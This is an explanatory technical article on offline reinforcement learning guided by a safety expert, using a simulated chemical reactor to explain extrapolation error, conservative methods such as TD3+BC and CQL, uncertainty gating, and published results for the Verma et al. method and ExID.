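# Guiding offline reinforcement learning with a safety expert

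## Offline reinforcement learning, rarely seen states and the safety expert

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to learn how to make a sequence of decisions. In the usual form, called online, the program acts, observes what follows, adjusts and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed dataset of past decisions and gains no new experience during training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as an example in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients, but hospitals already hold records of what physicians did and what happened next.

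An offline policy gets no correction in situations that the dataset barely covers. These tend to include dangerous situations, because competent people avoid them. One remedy is to have the policy follow a safety expert in those situations, meaning a source of actions that engineers or clinicians trust to be safe, even if those actions earn little reward. The subject is named after work that Verma and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2022.

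### A reactor and its logs

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) simulates a chemical reactor in which a heat-releasing reaction produces a polymer. The training data came from running conventional feedback controllers on the simulated reactor with randomised settings. A simplified version of this reactor, with invented numbers, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

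A state s is the set of sensor readings at a given minute: temperature, concentration and feed rate. An action a is a setting of the coolant valve. The plant earns a reward r for every minute of on-specification product. A policy π maps states to actions, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten minutes later than the first counts for about a third as much. Cost is a separate signal, say 1 for every minute above the temperature limit and 0 otherwise. Engineers keep it apart from reward because, if the two were combined, enough extra polymer would outweigh an overheated reactor.

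The behaviour policy is whatever produced the log, here nearly a year of automatic control mixed with the habits of different shifts. The states and actions in the log form its support. Suppose the log covers half a million minutes. In 36 of those minutes the temperature was around 92 °C and rising, and in all 36 the operators opened the coolant valve fully. The log therefore contains few near-accidents and only one response to them.

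### Why the critic overrates unseen actions

Most offline methods train a critic, a function Q(s,a) that estimates the return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For each logged transition from s to the next state s′, training moves Q(s,a) towards a target:

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

The target adds the logged reward to the discounted value of the best next action at s′. The log contains s′, but the maximum ranges over every valve setting, including settings that nobody used there. For those settings, the critic can only extrapolate from other states and settings.

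Suppose s′ is the reactor at 92 °C, and the true returns for a valve that is fully, three-quarters, half and one-quarter open are 5, 4, 0 and −20. The critic has data for the fully open valve and estimates its return correctly. Its errors on the other three settings are −3, +7 and −4, which average to zero, so its four estimates are 5, 1, 7 and −24. The maximum is 7, for the half-open valve, whose true return is 0. The target for the preceding minute therefore contains 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, when the best available action would give only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Training carries this overestimate into the value of the preceding state, and then into the state before that. It also pushes the policy towards actions with high Q values, and so towards the half-open valve.

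Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this extrapolation error. They point out that the error need not be positive on average, but maximisation turns it into a persistent overestimate. An online learner would try the half-open valve, watch the temperature climb and lower its estimate. Overestimates can even help an online learner, because they lead it to explore what it has not tried. An offline learner never tries the half-open valve, so its estimate stays at 7.

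They trained a standard actor-critic algorithm (one that trains a policy alongside the critic) on fixed data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents learned side by side from the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced it. The other did far worse in every trial. In a second test, the data came from an already trained expert, and the learner soon drifted to actions the expert never took while its value estimates diverged. The estimates were also unstable on a large dataset that they collected with heavy random exploration, despite its wide coverage. According to Durkin and colleagues, the usual ways of stabilising online learning, such as computing targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic, reduce the overestimation only slightly.

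### Unseen actions and unseen states

Opening the valve halfway at 92 °C is an out-of-distribution action because the log includes the state but not the action. A reactor at 110 °C never appears in the log, so it is an out-of-distribution state, in which every action is unfamiliar. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) observe in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training queries the critic at unseen actions but not at unseen states, because the target uses only next states from the dataset. Unseen actions therefore cause problems during training, while unseen states become a problem when the finished policy runs.

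That is accurate when every next state in the log is also the start of another logged transition. Gangopadhyay, Wang and colleagues argue in *Integrating Domain Knowledge for handling Limited Data in Offline RL* (2024) that small datasets break this assumption. They took an expert dataset for Mountain Car, a toy task in which a weak car must get out of a valley, and kept only the first 10% of the samples. A leading offline method performed much worse with the reduced dataset, and its critic assigned high values to non-expert actions in the removed states.

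Errors in unseen states also accumulate. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that imitates perfect action labels and errs with probability ε on states like those in its training data. Over a run of H decisions, the best possible upper bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner could visit new states and collect correct labels there, the bound would grow with Hε. For a run of 100 decisions and an error rate of 1%, those terms are 100 and 1. The bounds differ because one mistake can take the policy to a state outside the data, where nothing limits its error rate and it may stay for the rest of the run. This is a worst case, and many plants return to normal by themselves, but a reactor that heats itself does not.

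### Two ways of staying close to the data

The standard response to overestimation is a behaviour constraint, a term or rule that keeps the learned policy near the behaviour policy or inside its support. A very simple version comes from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They took TD3, an online actor-critic algorithm, and added behaviour cloning, which is plain imitation of logged actions. The resulting method, TD3+BC, looks for the policy that maximises the average over the dataset of

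λQ(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first term rewards actions that the critic rates highly. The second penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between them, and since the size of Q depends on the units of reward, Fujimoto and Gu divide by it:

λ = α / (average of |Q(s,a)| over the data), with α = 2.5

If the critic's values average 500 in absolute value, λ is 0.005; if they average 5, it is 0.5. In both cases the first term has a typical size of 2.5, while the imitation penalty is at most 4 for an action scaled between −1 and 1. In the reactor, the penalty discourages half-opening the valve at 92 °C because every logged action in that state opens it fully.

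On 15 datasets from simulated walking robots, TD3+BC reached a total score of 979.3, against 595.3 for imitation alone. Without the imitation term, performance collapsed on nearly all the datasets except some of those generated by random behaviour. Changing α to 1, which favours imitation, or to 4, which favours the critic, lowered the scores on some tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes TD3+BC as a simple, strong baseline.

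Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves the policy alone and changes the critic instead. In the form that Kumar and colleagues derive for a finite set of actions, the critic minimises the average over the dataset of

α · [ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a) ] + ½ · (Q(s,a) − y)²

The last term is the ordinary fit to the target y. The logarithm is a soft version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down whichever actions currently have the highest values, while the term −Q(s,a) pushes the logged action back up. Here α weights the penalty and is unrelated to the 2.5 of TD3+BC. With the earlier estimates of 5, 1, 7 and −24, the logarithm is 7.13 and the bracket is 2.13. About 88% of the downward push falls on the half-open valve and 12% on the fully open one, which also gets a full unit of upward push. Repeated updates bring the estimate for the half-open valve, which the data don't support, below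 the estimate for the logged, fully open one.

Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the critic's estimate of the policy's value is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. The required α shrinks as the data grows. The theorem covers only states in the dataset. TD3+BC is limited in the same way, because its penalty compares the policy's action with a logged action a. The dataset has no logged action at 110 °C, so both methods will output a valve setting there that neither objective has directly constrained.

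Some constraints take future states into account. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup wanted their policy to favour both familiar actions and actions that lead to familiar states. But a failed pump can heat the reactor whichever actions the policy favours, and favouring familiar states doesn't determine what the policy should do in an unfamiliar one. Fujimoto and Gu report that policies from every offline method they examined varied widely in performance from one episode to the next, so a good average could hide some very bad runs. They suspect that the policies generalise poorly to unobserved states, but they did not isolate the cause.

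### Measuring how little the data covers

If the expert took over everywhere, the learned policy would be pointless, so the system needs to measure how far a state or action lies from the data. The relevant quantity is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it. More data would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, such as random variation in the raw material.

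The most direct measure is a visit count. In the analysis of CQL, the error that sampling introduces into the target for a state-action pair is, with high probability, at most C/√n, where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the log and C is a constant. If C is 6, a pair with 10,000 visits has a bound of 0.06, and the fully open valve at 92 °C, with 36 visits, has a bound of 1. The half-open valve has no visits, so the formula would divide by zero, and Kumar and colleagues substitute a very large finite number. Counting works when states are few and discrete, but sensor readings rarely repeat exactly, so someone has to decide which temperatures count as the same state.

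A second measure compares several critics trained from different random starting points. Suppose five critics estimate the value of the fully open valve at 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.2 and 4.8, and the half-open valve at 9, −1, 14, 3 and 10. The half-open valve has the higher mean, 7 against 5, but its standard deviation is 5.3 against 0.14. A common way to use this disagreement is to rank the actions by their lowest estimates, which puts the fully open valve ahead, at 4.8 against −1. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that this often requires many critics and tends to mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.

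They also explain why a bigger log may not help. In their example, an operator decides each period whether to keep running a worn machine or replace it. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a very long record contains almost no data on running a badly worn machine. Reactor logs from careful shifts similarly contain little data on the states where a safety expert would have to act.

Dropout variance gives a similar signal using a single critic. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units, and if it stays on after training, each pass through the network gives a slightly different estimate. The variance is the mean of the squared estimates minus the square of their mean. Four passes of 4, 6, 5 and 5 for the fully open valve have a mean of 5 and a variance of 25.5 − 25 = 0.5. Four passes of 3, 11, 0 and 14 for the half-open valve have a mean of 7 and a variance of 81.5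 − 49 = 32.5. Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used 100 passes. They tested the measure on a simulated lunar lander by deleting all data from one half of the space, and the variance was higher in that half. This is encouraging, but a gap that large is easier to detect than a thin band of near-accidents next to dense normal data, and neural networks are known to make confident predictions on inputs unlike anything in their training data.

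A measure can also miss unfamiliar states because of how it is trained. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Behavioral Supervisor Tuning*, trained a separate network to distinguish logged actions from random ones, and used its output to strengthen or relax the imitation term of TD3+BC. The random actions are all paired with logged states, so the network learns to recognise an odd valve setting at a logged temperature such as 92 °C, but its training does not prepare it for an unlogged one such as 110 °C.

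### What a safety expert can be, and where it acts

The simplest expert is a set of rules, such as opening the coolant valve fully above 90 °C. Rules are easy to inspect but give no action in states they don't cover. A hand-built controller, such as an emergency cooling routine, gives an action in every state, although its designers will have tuned it for only some of them. The expert can also be a learned policy, such as one trained to keep cost low without regard to production. If it was trained on the same logs as the agent, it also has little or no data on the states that those logs rarely contain.

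A gate then sets the expert's weight in each state. The weight could be 0 when the standard deviation of the five critics' estimates for the proposed action is below 1, rise linearly between 1 and 3, and be 1 above that. For the half-open valve at 92 °C, the standard deviation is 5.3, so the expert gets full weight.

Designers can bring in the expert at three different places. The first is the training loss. Gangopadhyay and colleagues turned a small decision tree of rules into a teacher network and added a penalty to the CQL objective:

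λ · [ Q(s,a_critic) − Q(s,a_teacher) ]²

The term applies in logged states that the rules cover, and λ (again a new weight) runs from 0 to 1. If the critic prefers a half-open valve, valued at 7, and the teacher prefers a fully open one, valued at 5, the squared bracket is 4. Training narrows the gap until the two agree or the other terms balance this one. The expert is not used to run the plant afterwards, so its influence remains only in the critic's weights. Any benefit in states outside the log depends on how well the critic generalises.

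The second place is a choice between two actions. The learned policy and the expert each propose one, and the system defers to the expert when a comparison favors the expert's action. Gangopadhyay and colleagues use this kind of comparison during training to decide when the critic is good enough to revise the teacher. The critic's actions must have both a higher average value and a lower average dropout variance. If we apply this test to the single decision at 92 °C, the half-open valve has a higher value than the fully open valve (7 against 5) but also a higher variance (32.5 against 0.5), so the system keeps the expert's choice to open the valve fully.

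The third is a run-time check that blocks a proposed action and may also name a replacement. Only this is a veto, because it holds however high the critic's estimate is. A large enough advantage elsewhere in the objective can outweigh a penalty in the loss, and a method that chooses between two actions may not choose the expert's. Shields are the strictest version. They compute the veto from a model of the environment so that the remaining actions meet a stated safety bound. Durkin and colleagues also intervene at run time, but they adjust the proposed action and never refuse it outright, shifting it downhill on a cost surface that a network has learned.

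Run-time overriding predates its use in offline learning. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, applied it to online learning in five simple video games. A typical rule forbade moving up when a car was close and directly above, and the program replaced a forbidden move with a random permitted one. With the rules active throughout training, the best score rose from 27.3 to 30.5 in the road-crossing game Freeway and from 2,780 to 3,820 in Ms. Pac-Man. Deaths and collisions fell in every game, though not to zero. The rules covered only one step ahead, and sometimes no safe move was left by the time they applied. The program then picked any move.

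Those score gains do not rule out a downside to overriding actions, because Nikonova and colleagues deliberately chose games in which scoring depends mostly on staying alive. Their learner also had the advantage of training on each replacement move and its outcome, which the reactor policy does not. When a veto changes the action of a policy that has finished offline training, the critic's estimate of the blocked action does not change, and the policy will propose the same action the next time the reactor reaches 92 °C.

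## Experiments that build the expert into training

An expert in the training loss changes the policy or the critic itself, unlike a veto. Two offline methods use an expert this way to address states that the log barely covers. Verma, Bharadwaj and colleagues presented one at a 2022 workshop as *Guiding Offline Reinforcement Learning Using a Safety Expert*, and Verma, Kalwar and colleagues (2024) published a conference paper with the same title. Gangopadhyay and colleagues built the other, ExID, on CQL in 2024.

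### Copying the expert in rare states

Verma and colleagues treat states that rarely appear in the training data as uncertain, and train the policy to copy the safety expert in those states. Suppose the cut-off for the reactor is 100 minutes. The log contains only 36 minutes at around 92 °C, so that state is uncertain and training moves the policy towards the emergency cooling routine. If the log contains 40,000 minutes at 75 °C, the expert does not affect training in that state and the policy learns to pursue production.

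The two versions describe the copying differently. In 2022, Verma and colleagues modified TD3+BC so that in uncertain states the agent both copies the expert and maximises long-term reward. In their 2024 version, the agent copies the expert in uncertain states and maximises reward in all others. Both abstracts describe the loss only in words, so it is unclear whether the algorithm changed or only its description.

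The difference could matter a great deal. As an illustration (this is not their formula), take the TD3+BC objective and, in rare states, replace the logged action with the expert's:

λQ(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a_expert)²

The valve's position runs from −1 (closed) to 1 (fully open), so half-open is 0. The expert opens the valve fully, λ is 0.5, and the critic values fully open at 5 but wrongly values half-open at 7. The two positions then tie, with fully open scoring 0.5 × 5 − 0 = 2.5 and half-open scoring 0.5 × 7 − 1 = 2.5. If the critic had valued half-open at 9, half-open would have won by 3.5 to 2.5. When the objective combines reward with the expert's guidance, a large enough overestimate can therefore outweigh the guidance meant to correct it.

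If the policy is trained only to copy the expert in rare states, the Q term disappears at 92 °C. The fully open valve then scores 0 and the half-open valve scores −1, however high the critic's estimate for the half-open valve. But the policy would also copy the expert's mistakes. If the best response to some rare state were a three-quarters open valve and the expert always opened it fully, nothing in the objective would lead the policy to the better setting.

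Copying can also improve the critic. In TD3 and the methods derived from it, the training target uses the policy's own next action in place of the maximum over all actions:

y = r + γQ(s′,π(s′))

Once the policy opens the valve fully at 92 °C, the target for the preceding minute contains the correct value, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, instead of the 6.3 that came from the half-open valve. The critic then learns the value of approaching 92 °C when the expert's action follows. If that value is low, the policy can learn to stay away from 92 °C, which it cannot learn from a veto added after training.

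In 2024, Verma and colleagues claimed that an expert can guide any existing value-based or actor-critic method. This is a broad claim because many value-based methods have no separate policy to train. They take the action with the highest Q value, so the expert has to change either the Q values or how the method uses them to choose an action. The abstract does not explain how the expert does this, but ExID is one example of how it could work.

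### What a count of states leaves out

Count-based uncertainty is highest for states that were never visited. But an ordinary offline loss averages over logged states, which do not include a reactor at 110 °C. To train a policy to copy the expert at that temperature, engineers would have to invent sensor readings and query the expert on them. A rule set or a controller can be queried without risk, which is one of its advantages over a log. Neither abstract mentions querying the expert on invented states.

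Rare states that do appear in the log still have little effect on training. If each training update uses a random batch of 256 logged minutes, one of the 36 minutes at 92 °C appears about once in every 54 batches. The policy could fit these minutes poorly for a long time with almost no increase in its average loss. Engineers can correct for this by sampling rare states more often or giving them larger weights, but they have to do it deliberately.

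A count also measures how common a state is, not how dangerous it is. A restart after a holiday may happen only once a year and go smoothly every time. Conversely, a badly run plant may spend thousands of minutes close to its temperature limit, and the gate would classify those minutes as well known and not use the expert.

Counting states also does not detect out-of-distribution actions. If operators always held the valve a quarter open at 75 °C, that state would be common, but opening the valve halfway would still be out of distribution. The expert would not intervene, so the behaviour constraint of the underlying offline method would have to protect against that action.

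### The claimed results

In 2022, Verma and colleagues tested their method on two sets of benchmark datasets. They report that it did better than TD3+BC on some control tasks and about as well on others, with a lower chance of unsafe actions in sparse regions of the state space. In a 2024 paper, Verma and colleagues claim more generally that guided algorithms can outperform their unguided counterparts and take fewer unsafe actions while staying competitive. The abstracts give no scores and do not identify the expert.

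These claims are encouraging but hard to evaluate. TD3+BC has no expert, so a guided version has extra information as well as a different loss. One could test whether the gate on rare states helps by comparing it with the same expert applied in every state or switched in at run time, but the abstracts report neither comparison.

They also don't define "unsafe action". Counting overheated minutes would measure safety directly, but counting departures from the expert's action would be nearly circular, because the training loss rewards agreement with the expert whether or not the expert is right.

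### How ExID turns rules into a teacher

An earlier workshop paper, *Domain Knowledge Guided Offline Q Learning*, proposed using domain knowledge during training to handle out-of-distribution actions. Gangopadhyay and colleagues focus on states missing from the log.

The experiments start with small decision trees. The one for Mountain Car pushes the car left when it is slow and near the bottom of the valley, and right otherwise. The tree for Cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, is a published one. The Lunar Lander tree uses the questions from a published tree, but its answers are the actions of a mediocre policy trained online. The rules for MiniGrid, a set of small mazes, check the squares in front and to either side and steer the agent away from obstacles.

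The researchers then had to convert the tree into a network that could change during training. For Mountain Car, they drew states at random from the full range of positions and speeds, recorded the tree's action in each, and trained a teacher network to imitate those actions. MiniGrid observations encode a map, so there they collected states by running a fixed policy with random actions.

Next they trained a CQL critic on the log, adding a penalty equal to λ times the squared gap between the critic's value for its own action and its value for the teacher's. In an example where the critic values its own action, a half-open valve, at 7 and the teacher's, a fully open valve, at 5, one update on the penalty alone with λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1 moves the values to 6.8 and 5.2. Each update shrinks the remaining gap by a fifth, so after ten updates the gap is about 0.2.

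On its own, the penalty would bring both values to 6, although the true returns are 0 for the half-open valve and 5 for the fully open one. It narrows the gap between the values without using any information about the returns. In the reactor, the log contains the fully open valve, so the rest of the loss, the ordinary fit to the log, pulls that action's value back towards 5, and the penalty lowers the half-open valve's value with it. Where the log also lacks the teacher's action, no recorded reward corrects either value.

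Gangopadhyay and colleagues keep the teacher fixed during an initial warm start. After that, they use the test of average value and average dropout variance every fifteen training episodes to decide whether the critic may revise the teacher. They estimate the variance from ten passes through the network. If the test permits a revision, the teacher learns from the critic, and its revised actions are used in the penalty.

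### A conditional proof

Gangopadhyay and colleagues give a short proof that the method can bring a policy closer to the best possible one. Let V*(s) be the highest return achievable from state s, and Q*(s,a) the return from taking action a and acting perfectly afterwards. The shortfall of a policy from its starting state s₀ is

V*(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = expected sum over t of γᵗ · [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,π(s_t)) ]

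Each bracket is the return that the policy gives up by its action at time t. Suppose the best action at 92 °C is to open the valve fully, with a Q* of 5, and opening it halfway has a Q* of 0. Opening it halfway then gives up 5. If the reactor has a 10% chance of being at 92 °C after ten minutes, following the teacher at that moment reduces the shortfall by 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1 × 5, or about 0.17.

The proof splits the sum into states that the rules cover and all other states. It assumes that the teacher's action is better than the unguided policy's in the covered states, and that the other states contribute about as much as before. The first assumption is already close to the conclusion. The second can fail, because a different action at 92 °C leads to different states. Full cooling might take the reactor into a cold region that the log doesn't cover, and the policy might do badly there.

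### Tests with most of the map missing

Gangopadhyay and colleagues used three kinds of dataset for Mountain Car, Cart-pole and Lunar Lander. Expert data came from a trained policy, replay data from the learning history of an online agent, and noisy data from a trained policy with random actions mixed in. They kept 10% of each dataset and then deleted a region that the rules cover: positions above −0.8 in Mountain Car, cart velocities above −1.5 in Cart-pole and lander angles below −0.04 in Lunar Lander.

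The Mountain Car deletion is drastic because the reduced log contains neither the car's starting positions nor the flag it has to reach. The log covers only the upper part of the left-hand slope. In the standard version of the task, the track runs from −1.2 to 0.6, the car starts between −0.6 and −0.4, and the flag is at 0.5.

The baselines were eight offline algorithms: plain imitation (BC), CQL, BCQ (which limits the policy to actions resembling the logged ones), QR-DQN, REM, BVE, CRR and MCE. For a fair comparison, Gangopadhyay and colleagues gave the baselines the rules too. Each baseline followed the rules in states outside the reduced log and its own learned policy elsewhere. The experiment therefore compares switching to an expert at run time with including the expert's guidance in the loss.

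The table gives average returns over three training runs. Mountain Car subtracts a point per time step until the car reaches the flag, so −125 means about 125 steps. Cart-pole adds a point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. The rules alone scored −159.9 in Mountain Car, 57.0 in Cart-pole and 52.5 in Lunar Lander.

| Task and dataset | CQL with rules, reduced log | Best of the eight baselines, reduced log | ExID, reduced log | CQL, full log |
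|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, expert | −167.5 | −147.7 (REM) | −125.5 | −128.6 |
| Mountain Car, replay | −140.4 | −136.3 (REM) | −105.8 | −135.4 |
| Mountain Car, noisy | −179.8 | −135.0 (REM) | −109.9 | −107.1 |
| Cart-pole, expert | 121.8 | 225.8 (BC) | 307.2 | 364.1 |
| Cart-pole, replay | 132.0 | 180.7 (REM) | 340.3 | 250.0 |
| Cart-pole, noisy | 92.6 | 161.0 (QR-DQN) | 228.6 | 180.4 |
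| Lunar Lander, expert | 65.4 | 65.4 (CQL) | 161.3 | 167.7 |
| Lunar Lander, replay | 61.8 | 136.6 (BC) | 156.0 | 187.7 |
| Lunar Lander, noisy | 5.0 | 101.6 (BCQ) | 163.6 | 111.0 |

ExID beat every baseline on all nine reduced datasets, and on five of them it scored higher than CQL trained on the full log. The MiniGrid results cover only replay data. There, ExID scored 0.79 in a maze with moving obstacles and 0.46 in one with lava, compared with 0.59 and 0.29 for the best baseline and 0.92 and 0.53 for CQL trained on the full log.

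Gangopadhyay and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of at least 27% over existing algorithms on limited data. Compared with the best baseline on each of the nine datasets in the table, the improvement ranges from 14% to 147% and is below 27% on four. Percentages are also a poor measure for Lunar Lander, where one baseline scored −681.67 and the zero point is arbitrary. Three training runs is a small sample, and for Cart-pole with expert data and Lunar Lander with replay data, ExID's lead is smaller than the standard deviation of its own scores.

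The run-time switch was at a disadvantage in Mountain Car. It used the rules on most of the track, so a baseline's score depended at least as much on how good the rules were as on how well the baseline had learned. ExID did better than the rules in the same deleted region, possibly because Mountain Car is very regular. A good policy pushes in the direction the car is already moving, and the left-hand slope contains movement in both directions, so a network can learn the pattern there and apply it to the rest of the track. This may not work for a reactor, whose behavior at 110 °C may not follow the pattern it shows at 75 °C.

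In the part of Mountain Car's state space deleted from the training data, CQL's critic overrated non-expert actions, while ExID's critic gave similar values to ExID's chosen actions and the expert's. The penalty applies only to logged states, so this is evidence that its effect carried over to states missing from the data. The result comes from one task, in a region that the rules covered.

### Which parts of the method matter

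A comparison on Mountain Car tests the effect of a small log separately from the effect of a log with gaps. Plain CQL scored somewhat lower with fewer samples or with part of the state space deleted, and lowest with both. ExID's score also depended on which states were missing. It was −121.89 without positions above −0.5 and −151 without positions below −0.5, although the paper's text describes the deletion above −0.5 as the harmful one.

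Gangopadhyay and colleagues used this experiment to choose the deletions for their main tests. They left some states covered by the rules in the log so that the penalty could take effect. This is a reasonable test of the method under the conditions it was designed for, but the results don't apply to a log that barely overlaps with the rules. They list the need for this overlap among the method's limitations, along with its dependence on the quality of the rules and its restriction to discrete actions. Because of that last restriction, the engineers would have to divide the range of the reactor's valve into a fixed number of settings.

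The Cart-pole experiments removed parts of the method in turn. When the teacher stayed fixed after the warm start, its mediocre rules held the policy back. Dropping the penalty after the warm start made the policy settle on a worse solution. Removing the warm start also hurt performance, because a critic that had not yet learned from the teacher could overwrite the teacher's rules. A warm start of 30 episodes worked best.

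The weight λ needed similarly careful tuning. Setting it too high or too low reduced the return. A value of 0.5 worked well in most tasks, but MiniGrid needed 0.1. These comparisons relied on running the policies in the simulator. A plant or hospital that uses offline learning because it cannot experiment would have no comparable way to choose λ.

### Better and worse rules

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also tested five rule sets with the Lunar Lander expert data. An optimal set did about as well as the mediocre one from the main experiments, which suggests that revising the teacher can correct moderate faults. A set with a lower average return still improved on CQL, though the policy took longer to learn. A set with highly uncertain results made the policy's results uncertain too, and the policy ended up only slightly better than CQL.

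The fifth set contained very bad actions, and the policy trained with it did worse than CQL with no expert. So a bad teacher can do harm even when the method is able to revise it. The warm start may explain this. Its penalty raises the critic's values for the teacher's actions, and the same critic is later used to compare the policy's actions with the teacher's. If the warm start leaves the critic overrating bad actions, the estimated difference may be too small to overturn them.

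### Two jobs for uncertainty

Both methods measure uncertainty. Verma and colleagues use it to bring in the expert, with a stronger case for copying the expert in rarer states. ExID applies its penalty in every logged state that the rules cover, however rare, and uses uncertainty to decide when the critic may revise the expert.

Underestimating uncertainty therefore causes a different problem in each method. With Verma and colleagues' gate, the expert isn't used in a state where the policy needed it. In ExID, the critic may overwrite a sound rule. Overestimating uncertainty is less dangerous but can reduce return, because the policy either copies a cautious expert too often or follows a mediocre teacher for too long.

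ExID's test also compares averages, which can hide the states that matter most. If there are 100 logged states, the dropout variance might be 0.3 for the critic's action and 0.8 for the teacher's in 99 of them. In the remaining state, at 92 °C, it might be 32.5 for the critic's action and 0.5 for the teacher's. The critic would still have the lower average variance, about 0.62 compared with 0.80. If its actions also have a higher average value, the critic passes the test, and the revision could replace the teacher's full cooling at 92 °C with the half-open valve. Testing each state separately or exempting a short list of emergency rules from revision would prevent this.

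### Return is not a count of accidents

ExID's results table reports only returns. Mountain Car has no unsafe events to count. Lunar Lander penalises crashes, but its return also includes points for a smooth approach and deductions for fuel, so a higher return does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

The lava maze shows the problem most clearly. In the standard version, reaching the goal earns a reward somewhat below 1, depending on the time taken, and every other outcome earns 0. ExID's average of 0.46 could mean that half the runs earned 0.92 and the other half earned 0, either because they ended in lava or because they wandered until time ran out without touching it. An engineer would regard those as very different policies, but both would get the same score.

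ExID's gain is therefore evidence that rules can compensate for missing data, and only indirect evidence about safety. Verma and colleagues do claim a reduction in unsafe actions, but its size is hard to know because the abstracts include no figures for it.

### Later work with and without an expert

Both methods are early results, and no independent replication of either seems to have appeared. Later researchers have questioned whether rare states call for an expert. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) instead uses a learned model of the environment that predicts one step ahead. An extra term in the training objective steers the policy towards actions that lead back to states in the dataset when the current state is unfamiliar, and discourages unseen actions when it is familiar.

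For the reactor, this would mean choosing the valve setting that the model predicts will bring the temperature from 110 °C back into the logged range. This approach needs no emergency routine, which is attractive where nobody has written one. But the model has to predict the reactor's behaviour in a state outside its data, and states within the logged range may also be unsafe if the log includes careless shifts. A comparison of this approach with a safety expert, using the same log and counting accidents separately, would be very useful.

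Other researchers have kept the expert and given it better information than the agent has. In *Leveraging Fully-Observable Solutions for Improved Partially-Observable Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wijesundara and colleagues (2025) use an expert that sees the full state to guide the training of an agent that sees only part of it. Their method, CO-CQL, adds to the policy loss a penalty for differences between the expert's choice of action and the agent's, which is based only on what the agent has observed so far. The expert's influence doesn't depend on how rare the state is. They report that CO-CQL outperformed other leading offline algorithms on a wide variety of tasks.

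A safety expert may well have such an advantage, for example if it was tuned in a simulator that exposes the concentration of catalyst inside the reactor. Copying the expert can then produce bad results even if the expert is perfect. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, and the expert opens the valve fully in the dangerous one and a quarter of the way in the harmless one. An agent that sees both equally often and copies the expert will open the valve fully only half the time in either situation. If the returns in the dangerous situation are 5 for fully open and −20 for a quarter open, the agent's average return there is −7.5.

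## How expert guidance interacts with staying close to the data

A behaviour constraint pulls the policy towards the logged action, and a safety expert pulls it towards the action the expert would take. These can be the same action, for example if the operators and the expert both open the coolant valve fully when a reactor is at 92 °C. But the expert is most useful in states where the operators did something else, and in those states its guidance conflicts with the constraint. The policy's action then depends on how the designers combine the two, which the abstracts by Verma and colleagues don't specify.

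### Two pulls on one action

This example uses an illustrative loss, not one from a published method. The action a is the position of the valve that feeds raw material into the reactor, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). In a rare state where the temperature is rising, the operators left the valve at 0.8, while the expert would cut it to 0.2. More feed makes more polymer, so the critic's estimate Q rises linearly with a, and λ times the slope of Q is 0.2. The gate u, which sets the expert's weight, is 0.9.

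One option is to let the gate trade one pull against the other. The policy then maximises

λQ(s,a) − (1 − u)(a − 0.8)² − u(a − 0.2)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = 0.8(1 − u) + 0.2u + 0.1 = 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.36

The weighted average of the two recommendations is 0.26, and the critic adds 0.1, an amount that grows with the slope. If the critic overestimated the value of extra feed so much that λ times the slope were 1.0, the policy would choose 0.76, almost the operators' setting, even with a gate of 0.9.

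The other option is to leave the offline method as it is and add the expert's term on top:

λQ(s,a) − (a − 0.8)² − u(a − 0.2)²

The maximum is now at a = 2.16/3.8, or about 0.57, an action that neither the operators nor the expert recommends. Raising the gate to 1 only brings it down to 0.55. The designers would have to weight the expert's term 13 times as heavily as the data term to get within 0.05 of the expert's setting.

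Adding a term also has the side effect of weakening the critic's influence on the policy in general. The two penalties have a combined weight of 1.9, compared with 1 in the trading version, so the critic moves the action by only 0.05 instead of 0.1. This would happen even if the expert's guidance added nothing to what the operators already knew.

### When the middle is unsafe

A compromise may be tolerable for the feed valve. If the risk rises steadily with the feed, 0.57 is safer than 0.8, though less safe than 0.2. But suppose a self-driving truck is approaching a stalled car. The logged drivers steered left, at −0.8, and the expert steers right, at 0.8. With equal weights, the sum of the squared penalties is smallest at 0, which takes the truck straight into the car. Averaging is dangerous whenever the safe actions form separate groups with unsafe actions between them.

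Even without an expert, imitation can produce an action unlike any in the log if the log contains several ways of doing something. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt drew 128 two-dimensional actions from four tight clusters, centred 0.8 above, below, left and right of the origin. Imitation that weighted all the samples equally chose an action outside every cluster. The average of the four centres is the origin, which is 16 standard deviations from each of them. When they gave less weight to samples from distant clusters, the policy settled in the right-hand cluster.

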